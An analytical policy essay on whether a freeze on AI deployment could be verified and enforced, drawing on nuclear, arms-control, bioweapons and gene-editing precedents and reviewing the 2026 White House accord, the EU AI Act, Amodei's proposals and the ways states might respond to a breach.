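In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from the start of test-ban talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own tests. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the United States and Britain stopped testing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had accepted the date for the talks but not the halt, and the Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said the Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer, but that the country would hold off testing "for the time being". The Soviet tests then stopped. The moratorium survived something close to a proven breach in its first week because Eisenhower chose to wait.

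The nuclear testing moratorium never became a treaty. In August 1959 Moscow promised not to test again unless "the Western Powers" did, according to *Atom Tests*, a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. Four months later, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) announced that the halt would expire on 31 December. He said the United States would then consider itself free to resume testing, and promised only to announce any resumption in advance.

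France had never joined the moratorium on nuclear tests, and it exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960 (ICAAD, *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*). Because France was a Western power, Moscow could have declared that day that its promise not to test was void, but it held back for another 18 months. Even after the fourth French test, in April 1961, the Soviet delegate in Geneva didn't raise the matter, although Moscow Radio called the test a blow to the talks (Papers Past, *A-Test by France*).

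Throughout the testing freeze, the United States couldn't tell whether the Soviet Union was cheating. In July 1961 a panel of scientists under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised President John F. Kennedy on whether to resume testing. The State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* says the panel didn't know whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret since November 1958. American intelligence had noticed some suspicious activity, but innocent explanations fit it equally well, and underground tests might have left no trace.

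The panel nevertheless saw no hurry. It estimated that the Soviet Union would need three to four years of extensive secret testing to overtake the United States in warhead technology, and it judged that no American test then under discussion was so urgent that a reasonable delay would matter. The United States could tolerate not knowing whether the Soviet Union was cheating because cheating would take years to produce an advantage. AI developers are often only months apart, so they would find the same uncertainty much harder to tolerate.

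The United States also carried out secret nuclear experiments. In 1959 weapons designers at the Los Alamos laboratory realised that an accident might set off a nuclear explosion in some bombs already in the stockpile. To check, they wanted to compress small amounts of nuclear material with ordinary explosive, an experiment that could release a tiny amount of nuclear energy. Eisenhower decided that this was "not a nuclear weapon test" and approved it. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) counts 35 such experiments at Los Alamos from January 1960, the most powerful of which released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of explosive. Hardly anyone outside the laboratory knew about the experiments until Eisenhower's science adviser published a memoir in 1976.

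Inspectors would probably have missed the Los Alamos experiments too. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a network of 170 monitoring posts, designed by experts in Geneva, that would have detected 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. A five-kiloton explosion is more than 20 million times as powerful as the largest Los Alamos experiment. The experiments served safety and were almost useless for designing new weapons, but the Soviet Union might well have called them a breach, and there was no agreed definition of a "test" to settle the argument. A freeze on AI "deployment" would face the same problem if a safety team ran a forbidden model to study it.

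### How the moratorium ended

On 26 July 1961 Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, that Soviet scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb. Khrushchev had told the scientists that the Americans might start testing first "and thereby help us", according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). He apparently expected whichever side broke the freeze to suffer politically, and preferred that it be Washington. The physicist Andrei Sakharov tried that month to talk him out of new tests, according to Sakharov.space.

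Five weeks later, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev's government announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. Time reported that Moscow blamed pressure from NATO as well as the French tests. Moscow could have argued that it had broken no promise, since Eisenhower had declared the moratorium expired and France had tested four times.

In 1961, the Soviet Union exploded 50 weapons in the atmosphere within 60 days. Their combined power exceeded that of all earlier tests by every country, according to the US Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*. The United States first responded on 15 September with a 2.6-kiloton underground explosion. In a note attached to Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), the White House complained that the Soviet Union had acted "without warning but after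 a great deal of preparation". The Americans had also prepared, digging tunnels in Nevada and aiming to be ready within 90 days, but only the Soviet government knew when testing would resume.

Restraint lasted almost 34 months without inspectors or a written agreement, despite a real provocation and constant suspicion, and then ended with two days' warning. A freeze on general release would leave AI developers open to the same surprise, since a developer that planned to leave could have several new models ready on the day it left, while one that had expected the freeze to last might have none.

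Two years later the three governments gave up on a complete ban because they couldn't agree on inspections. Burr and Montford report that Moscow offered two or three a year, while Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. This was an early case of the trade-off between transparency and security. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. Underground testing stayed legal, and another 713 nuclear tests took place at the Nevada Test Site by September 1992. A freeze on general release would leave a similar gap for AI.

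### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements and monitored compliance by national technical means, mainly satellites. The SALT I interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The ABM Treaty required any new radar for early warning of missile attack to stand at the edge of a country and face outwards, because one deep inside could help to guide a nationwide defence.

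*A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) explains that most early American complaints concerned grey areas, and that the two governments dealt with them by negotiating agreed statements, for instance on what counted as testing a system "in ABM mode". The radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, was more serious. American satellites found it under construction in 1983, and Washington accused Moscow of a gross violation the same year. Moscow answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

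Soviet officials knew that the radar violated the treaty. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the arms-control official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland. The Soviet government continued to deny the violation publicly for almost three more years. Few experts believed the denial, since anyone with a satellite photograph could check where the 30-storey building stood and which way it faced. Arms Control Wonk (2019) reports that even prominent American supporters of arms control, including Gerard Smith and Robert McNamara, criticised the Soviet government in print.

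Moscow then tried to get something in return for putting the breach right. A Soviet options paper, also published by George Washington University, suggested a halt to construction if Washington did likewise at its radars in Britain. As a last resort, Moscow might dismantle the equipment if both countries gave up their right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. In July 1988 a Soviet official made much the same offer in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. He said construction had already stopped the previous October. (A later report in the same newspaper dates the halt to October 1988, which can't be right if he had announced it in July.)

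Washington wouldn't accept the ten-year condition. After talks in Geneva broke down that summer, it declared new nuclear arms agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that Washington also considered calling the radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds for ending the treaty. In private, the two foreign ministers discussed ways for Moscow to save face. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the Soviet minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offering to turn the site into an international space centre that American experts could visit. One idea in the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* was to pair the dismantling with a joint statement on the treaty that would not commit the United States to stay in it.

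In September 1989 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to take the radar down unconditionally. A month later Shevardnadze publicly called it "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Some people, apparently in the military, had objected that Shevardnadze was neglecting Soviet interests. He replied that Moscow was saving the ABM Treaty and clearing the way for an agreement on strategic weapons, according to a second report in the Los Angeles Times (1989). *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reported that American officials had evidence by May 1990 that demolition had begun.

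The ABM Treaty survived a proven breach, and the forbidden conduct stopped after about seven years. The delay did little harm because the Soviet radar never entered service. Moscow also had a strong reason to save the treaty, because it was an obstacle to President Ronald Reagan's plans for a space-based missile defence. The United States stayed in the treaty until 2002, when it left, after giving the required notice, to build new defences.

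The closest AI equivalent to this radar is a very large data centre. Satellite images could reveal it and later show that the owner had torn it down. But a country accused of using a forbidden model has no structure to demolish publicly, and it could keep a copy of the model after announcing that it had deleted it.

### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union helped negotiate, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It came into force in 1975 with no inspection body. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

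At about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union began to enlarge its germ weapons programme. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Biopreparat and its military counterparts employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

The first strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. When the US government asked about it publicly in 1980, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that believable. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme from the inside. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it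 in 1992. Researchers led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped the Sverdlovsk victims' locations and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

The Soviet programme first came under public suspicion five years after the convention took effect in 1975, and the admission came 17 years after. The convention didn't restrain the Soviet Union, yet it is still in force, with more than 180 members. An agreement can survive without restraint, because its members can go on treating the text as binding while some of them do what it forbids.

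The Biological Weapons Convention survived partly because nobody gained much by leaving. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for disease. That fits the Oxford study's explanation of why the great powers accepted a ban without verification. An agreement can also last a long time if its members would rather not confront a breach publicly. When Pasechnik's evidence arrived, London and Washington raised it with Gorbachev privately because they didn't want to damage a reformer they were negotiating with.

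In 1992 Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, but the arrangement broke down within a few years without opening Russia's military laboratories. The State Department still says that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme. The visitors' access depended on the host's goodwill, so they couldn't establish whether the programme had ended. Embedded evaluators at AI companies have the same weakness.

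This case is the most worrying of the five for a freeze on internal deployment. Ordinary-looking laboratories did forbidden work with equipment that also had legal uses, and only an accident and a defector exposed them. A breach of an AI freeze would also be harder to leave unanswered. The United States could leave the Soviet breach unanswered because it didn't want germ weapons anyway, but a government that found its rival secretly using a much better AI model would want one too.

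### New START after the inspections stopped

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each, and the two countries extended it by five years in 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

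In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation altogether. President Vladimir Putin said he couldn't admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but his government promised to respect the limits, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. Russia also stopped exchanging data on its forces. Washington called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in reply, but it also said it would stay within the limits. Neither government responded to the loss of information by building more weapons.

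Countries can count most launchers from satellite images, because missile silos and submarines are large, but the images don't show how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone. Russia's last declared total, for September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Adding two warheads to a single missile would have breached the limit, and satellite images wouldn't have shown it.

Without inspectors, the US State Department could rule out a large Russian breach of the treaty but not a small one. For 2023, it couldn't confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit, but it was confident that there had been no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. For 2024, it judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Washington could accept that uncertainty because a few extra warheads hardly matter when each side has about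 1,500. With AI, a small number of copies of a forbidden model could do valuable research, so a breach too small for outsiders to detect could still matter.

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits on nuclear weapons for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, called this a "handshake between the two presidents" in The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. The White House press secretary said the offer sounded "pretty good", but the United States gave no formal answer. On 4 February 2026 Russia complained that the United States was deliberately ignoring the offer, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia claims US ignored offers to extend nuclear arms control agreement* (2026).

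New START expired the next day, leaving the two countries with no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). President Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated" (DW, 2026). He wanted a new one, and his officials wanted China in the talks (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, Fox News reported.

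Lavrov's position amounts to parallel restraint without an agreement, which has worked before. When the SALT I interim agreement expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union both announced that they would keep to its limits while they negotiated the next one, whereas in 2026 only Russia made such an announcement.

The evidence that the lack of inspections ended the treaty is mixed. Trump had other reasons to let it lapse, above all China's absence. But the undisputed violations concerned inspections and data, and Russia had no way left to prove that it had kept to the limits. The limits do seem to have held, at least roughly, for almost six years after the last inspection, but that isn't evidence that a new AI freeze could start without inspectors. By 2020 each side had spent nine years examining the other's missiles, and nobody has a comparable record of any rival's AI models.

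### He Jiankui and the edited babies

Scientists have also tried to hold back a technology without a treaty. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Those babies could later pass the edits on to their own children. The declaration was not binding, though many countries had laws or medical rules against the practice. China's rules for fertility clinics forbade it.

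He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, still edited a gene called CCR5 in human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV. According to Chinese investigators, he forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples between March 2017 and November 2018. Twin girls were born in autumn 2018 and a third child in 2019.

On 25 November 2018 *MIT Technology Review* reported on documents that He Jiankui's team had posted in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui, who had already prepared publicity videos, announced the births, and three days later he defended the work at a summit in Hong Kong. No inspector had caught him. Several scientists abroad had known about his plans or the pregnancy, and some had urged him to stop, but none had gone public. He wanted recognition, so he had to tell people eventually. If he had wanted only the result, the secret might have lasted much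 longer.

Scientists condemned He Jiankui, but his punishment came from the Chinese state. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and in December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China later made it a specific crime to implant edited human embryos.

Researchers mostly continued to hold back. In 2019 the biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to create edited babies as well, but Russia's health ministry considered it premature and he is not known to have gone ahead. No other team had announced the birth of an edited baby by the end of 2025. That year, however, American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos, and three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium.

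It helped that other scientists had little to gain by following He Jiankui. The method was risky, doctors already had safer ways to prevent HIV transmission, and anyone who followed him could go to prison. The comparison with AI therefore works best for individual researchers and small companies, which depend on their reputations and which a state can punish. It works badly for large AI developers, whose customers would immediately pay for a better model, and it doesn't work at all for a government that breaks its own freeze.

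### Comparing the five

| Case | What outsiders could see | Breach | Time to discovery | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Atmospheric tests, but not small underground ones | Soviet tests in November 1958 and from September 1961 (both arguable) | Days | US waited the first time and resumed testing the second | No agreed text; restraint lasted almost 34 months |
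| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Large radars | Krasnoyarsk radar | Found before completion; admitted six years later | US refused new arms agreements | Text survived and restraint returned |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Very little | Secret Soviet programme | 5 years to public suspicion, 17 to admission | Private protests, then visits | Text survived; Soviet restraint failed |
| New START after 2020 | Launchers, but not warheads | No inspections or data; perhaps a few extra warheads | Refusals at once; extra warheads unconfirmed | US withheld its data but kept the limits | Limits roughly held until the text expired |
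| Heritable genome editing | Little, unless the scientist publishes | He's experiment | About 20 months from first recruitment | Dismissal, prison and a stricter law | No treaty; restraint mostly held |

Whether an agreement has survived, as shown in the last column, is a poor guide to whether countries complied with it. The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force, yet the Soviet Union ran a vast forbidden programme while bound by it. New START is no longer in force, but while it was, each country probably stayed within a few warheads of its limit.

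Five cases are too few to give a success rate, and these five were chosen because each was instructive. A different selection could make freezes look more reliable. For example, scientists seem to have kept to the voluntary halt on some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. The sample also contains only breaches that came to light. If Pasechnik had not defected and the Sverdlovsk plant had not leaked anthrax, the Biological Weapons Convention might look like a success.

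No inspectors were at work in any of these cases when the breach happened, so the cases don't show how much better inspected freezes do. New START gave inspectors a right of entry, but their visits had already stopped, and Russia's refusal to let them return was part of the breach. Inspected agreements fail too. North Korea built nuclear weapons after international inspectors had monitored its reactors for years and had caught it giving a false account of its plutonium as early as 1992. The inspectors gave the world an earlier warning than it got about Biopreparat, but they didn't stop North Korea's programme.

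## What keeps a freeze in force after a breach

The inspectors in North Korea had no power to punish the violations they found. Who can punish a breach depends on who committed it. If a company breaks a freeze, the country it operates in can order it to stop, fine it or prosecute its managers, but only other states can respond to a breach by a state.

### The White House accord against the foreign-investment test

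The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the closest thing American developers have to a joint rule, though it doesn't freeze anything. If the same administration arranged a freeze, the agreement might well look similar.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks, has a useful standard for judging such agreements. It can make the parties to an investment accept conditions, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a writer whose team at CFIUS negotiated agreements with such conditions, applies that standard to the accord and finds nothing in it that legally compels the companies to change.

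The accord's verbs are a large part of the problem. The signatories "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. The article points out that a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The firmer "will" appears only where the companies say they "will meet regularly" to set standards. This criticism is slightly unfair, because Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes another sentence from the accord, in which the companies say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", so a company that never hired an auditor would be breaking its word, though not the law.

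According to CNA, the White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they would put their internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Less firmly, they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

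The dates make the accord easier to verify, since in January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are, but they do little for the rest of the test. An effective freeze has to forbid something, and the accord's auditors only assess whether a company's own controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing, so six auditors could monitor the companies by six different standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Because the accord is voluntary, those people would have no penalties to impose.

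Suppose a freeze used the same structure. An auditor who found staff working with a forbidden model would report to a committee of the company's own board. The committee's members answer to shareholders, and the company might be having its best quarter ever. The committee is supposed to make sure the problem gets fixed, but none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the government or the other five companies. Companies that had kept to the freeze might therefore never learn of the breach.

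### What self-policing can do

David Sacks thinks the leading companies can slow down without an outside rule. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", since their two companies set the frontier. He added that they had commercial reasons to slow down, because a model that enabled a damaging cyberattack would expose its developer to enormous liability claims, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.

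The holds of 2026 showed that much of this is right. A company that polices itself can also act faster than a government and knows its own models better. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord leaves room for innovation, including in safety.

Liability is a poor remedy for a broken freeze, however, because it compensates people for harm. A developer that secretly uses a forbidden model to write its own code may injure nobody, and then nobody can sue, even if the breach has put the developer months ahead of rivals who complied. Those rivals might have a claim if the freeze were a contract, but antitrust law makes companies wary of signing one. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei says he wants to keep liability and add regulation, and he doesn't think obeying the regulations should protect a company from lawsuits.

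### Fines and orders to stop

Among the laws already in force, the European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, to test the models itself, and to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission could stop a release only in Europe, and a developer could leave the European market and keep using the model at home. The Commission would also need to find a violation of the Act or a serious risk, and breaking a voluntary freeze may be neither.

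American state laws rely on fines and reports. California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion earns in about ten minutes. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028, which would be too late for a freeze in 2027. An audit can expose a breach, but it can't take a model out of service.

The maximum European fine is 3% of annual turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. That equals about 11 days of sales, while a developer that cheats hopes to gain months. The table shows how much a breach would have to raise sales to cover the maximum fine, assuming that half of every extra dollar of sales is profit.

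| How long the advantage lasts | Extra sales needed if the fine is certain | Extra sales needed if the chance of a fine is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24% | 12% |
| 6 months | 12% | 6% |
| 12 months | 6% | 3% |

A clearly better model could plausibly raise sales by 12% for half a year, so the maximum fine might not deter even a developer that was certain to pay it. The table also leaves out what the developer gains by using the model for research. An order to stop can do more than a fine because it shortens the time in which the cheater profits. A fine that grew with each day of the breach would help similarly.

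Congress has been considering such powers. The Frontier Act, introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also describes an AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep a means of shutting their systems down, so an order to stop would be easier to carry out.

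The word "imminent" limits how useful the Frontier Act would be for a freeze. A freeze works by keeping everyone well short of the danger, so a company could exceed the limit by a wide margin without posing an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's draft bill of October had the same weakness. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, it also set a high threshold of damage, required the danger to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and allowed only federal judges in the District of Columbia to stop a model.

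### Amodei's proposed federal rules

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes much more than his company's draft bill contains. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from Hot Air, summarises the proposals in detail. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test it for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.

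Amodei would also let an agency set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements, and block any model that passed a threshold without meeting that threshold's requirements. The agency wouldn't have to show that disaster was imminent. It could enforce a freeze by blocking training, internal use or release.

His last proposal is a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before a significantly more capable model may help to build the next one. That is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Enforcing a wait of this length requires detecting violations quickly. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion. If a regulator learned of a violation that late, a 60-day wait would already be over,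 and only a penalty could make up for the lost time. Embedded evaluators might notice a violation within days, which is a good reason to put both rules in the same law.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Could it stop a release? | Could it stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | No | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, in Europe | Hardly |
| California SB 53 | In force | No, only fine the developer | No |
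| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | No, only report | No |
| Frontier Act | Bill in the House | Probably, if catastrophe is imminent | Yes, on the same condition |
| Anthropic's October draft | Circulated in Congress | Yes, through a court | Perhaps |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal in an essay | Yes | Yes |

Critics doubt that regilators could use such powers well. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so approving models one at a time could give companies a "stamp of approval" while they continue to act dangerously. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports this objection and another from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says the proposed waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

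The objection about competence is serious for the capability thresholds, which depend on someone measuring a model correctly. It matters less for the waiting period, because once an official has judged whether a model is significantly more capable than the last one, they only have to track the time. thezvi worries more about bad faith, and says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows. If that is right, a company could also prepare risk reports that meet a federal rule but give the regulator very little information.

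The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that the rules would protect the leading companies, because only large, established developers could afford to comply. It adds that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture, one of its evaluators, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator might hesitate to report a breach if that much money were at stake, so a regulator should choose and pay the evaluators.

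The worry about newcomers depends on whom the law covers. Anthropic's June framework applied to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A critic quoted by Hot Air calls that cutoff outdated because today's frontier models take about 100 times as much. But according to Quartz (2026), the framework covered only developers that also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research and development. Those conditions would exempt most start-ups. A capability threshold also stops the front-runner first and lets the others catch up, which a cartel would have little reason to want.

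Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for doubt. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, had called the October draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the Frontier Act. After the November essay, he noted that this draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it did none of the sensible things in the essay. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants states to be free to go further. Anthropic could resolve the doubt by endorsing a bill that contains his five principles.

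Without a dedicated statute, the government has to rely on laws written for other purposes, as it did in June when it used an export law to suspend Fable and Mythos. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who find regulation by presidential decision less transparent, less accountable and less stable than ordinary law, and proposes an expert agency instead. For a freeze, the instability matters most, because an official who can punish a breach can also forgive it days later in exchange for something unrelated.

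### When the cheater is a state

If China or the United States broke a freeze, the other could respond in steps, starting with those that are easy to take and easy to reverse.

| Response | What the cheater loses | What the responding state risks | Can the state reverse a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Little, beyond having to explain itself | Delay | Yes |
| Matching resumption | The advantage it hoped to gain | The safety that the freeze provided | Partly |
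| Withdrawal of shared benefits | Joint computing or research | Its own share of them | Yes |
| Chip export controls | Future chips, but not those it has | Lost sales and a rival that makes its own | Partly |
| Sanctions and visa bans | Trade, finance and travel | The same, if the cheater retaliates | Slowly |
| Disruption of the project | The project itself | War | No |

Consultation gives a state suspected of a breach a chance to show that it complied, or to stop without admitting much. The talks need a deadline, because without one a state that is cheating will use the time to finish its work.

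Matching resumption means that if one side uses a forbidden model, the other starts using one of its own. This quickly removes the cheater's advantage if the other side has a comparable model ready. A freeze on deployment lets both sides keep training, so each can hold a finished model in reserve. Without that reserve, as under a freeze on training, the victim of a breach might need months to respond. But reserves also let a side that breaks the freeze do so faster. A matching response should stay in-house if possible, because a government can tell its developers to stop using a model but can't recall weights they have published.

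Shared benefits give a state something to lose if it breaches the freeze. Scher and colleagues propose offering members shared computing. Withholding it is a mild penalty that a government can lift within a day, and it works best on countries with few chips of their own. The United States and China, which have many, would have to build something else of value together before either could threaten to withhold it.

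Chip export controls are the most obvious American penalty, but the United States already uses them. A penalty deters cheating only if it would leave the cheater worse off, so the United States might have to relax its controls at the start of a freeze to be able to restore them after a breach. Amodei instead proposes coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls". This protects the American lead but leaves less to threaten China with. Export controls also act slowly, because a country keeps the chips it already has and would feel the shortage over years, while a breach can bring an advantage within months.

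The MIRI draft, best known for its limits on training, lists export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, the disruption of a forbidden project. These measures would frighten a medium-sized country that defied both superpowers, but they are less convincing against the superpowers themselves. The United States and China would be the founding members of the council that governs the agreement, and neither is likely to vote to punish itself. If one broke the freeze, the other would have to act alone against its largest rival, at great cost to its own economy. A breach by either would probably lead to talks, to the other resuming deployment as well, or to the end of the agreement.

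### Retaliation that starts by itself

An agreement can make retaliation automatic so that a cheater can't count on quick forgiveness. For example, if monitoring detects that one party has a forbidden model, the other party's limit could lapse after seven days. Retaliation then wouldn't depend on anyone's political courage, and a potential cheater couldn't expect to talk its way out.

The trouble is that an automatic rule responds to an alarm, and many alarms are false. Suppose a government thinks there is a one in ten chance that its rival is cheating. In any month, a cheating rival sets off an alarm with a probability of 15% and an innocent rival with a probability of 2%, which were the figures in the earlier example with false alarms. When an alarm sounds, the probability that the rival is really cheating is

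(0.1 × 0.15) / (0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.015 / 0.033, or about 45%.

More than half of the alarms would therefore come from an innocent rival, and an automatic rule would end the freeze each time.

If the government waited for another, independent alarm and got one, the probability would rise to about 86%. But a cheater sets off an alarm only once every six or seven months on average, and by then the damage may be done. Inspections are quicker, and Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections in their draft, meaning visits to a site that another party suspects. An innocent state could clear itself in a week, and a refusal to admit inspectors would also be informative.

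A sensible compromise is to automate only the steps a government can reverse. An alarm could trigger consultations within two days and suspend shared benefits until the accused state answers. Resuming deployment in response, or doing anything harsher, would require stronger evidence and a decision by a named leader. This would give up some deterrence, but it fits how Washington handled the Krasnoyarsk radar and New START disputes, when it penalised Moscow but stayed within the limits itself.

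### Agreeing in advance how a freeze ends

A freeze can also end without anyone cheating, and the parties need to be able to tell that apart from a breach. Suppose two governments freeze deployment "until models are safe enough", and one later decides that its newest model is safe enough and deploys it. That government will say the freeze has ended as agreed, but the other will call the deployment a breach, and the wording allows either reading. Retaliation could then begin over an honest disagreement. The nuclear test moratorium had much the same defect after Eisenhower declared it expired.

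A fixed date settles when the freeze ends, but both sides are tempted to cheat as the date approaches, and they have to guess how long safety research will take. Writing detailed conditions at the start for ending the freeze is no easier, because nobody yet knows which tests a safe model should pass.

It may be better to agree on a period first and on conditions later. The freeze would run for, say, three years, and on the first day the parties would set up a new organisation to specify, by the end of that period, the conditions under which development could safely continue. During the three years nobody could claim that the conditions had been met, because there wouldn't be any. Afterwards, the organisation would have three more years of research to draw on, and neither government would judge its own models.

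This design needs a rule for what happens if the organisation can't agree. If the freeze lapses by default, a government that wants to leave can end it by blocking every proposal. Blocking proposals would also let a government make the freeze permanent if it continues by default. The parties could reduce this problem by extending the freeze a few months at a time, with each extension shorter than the last.

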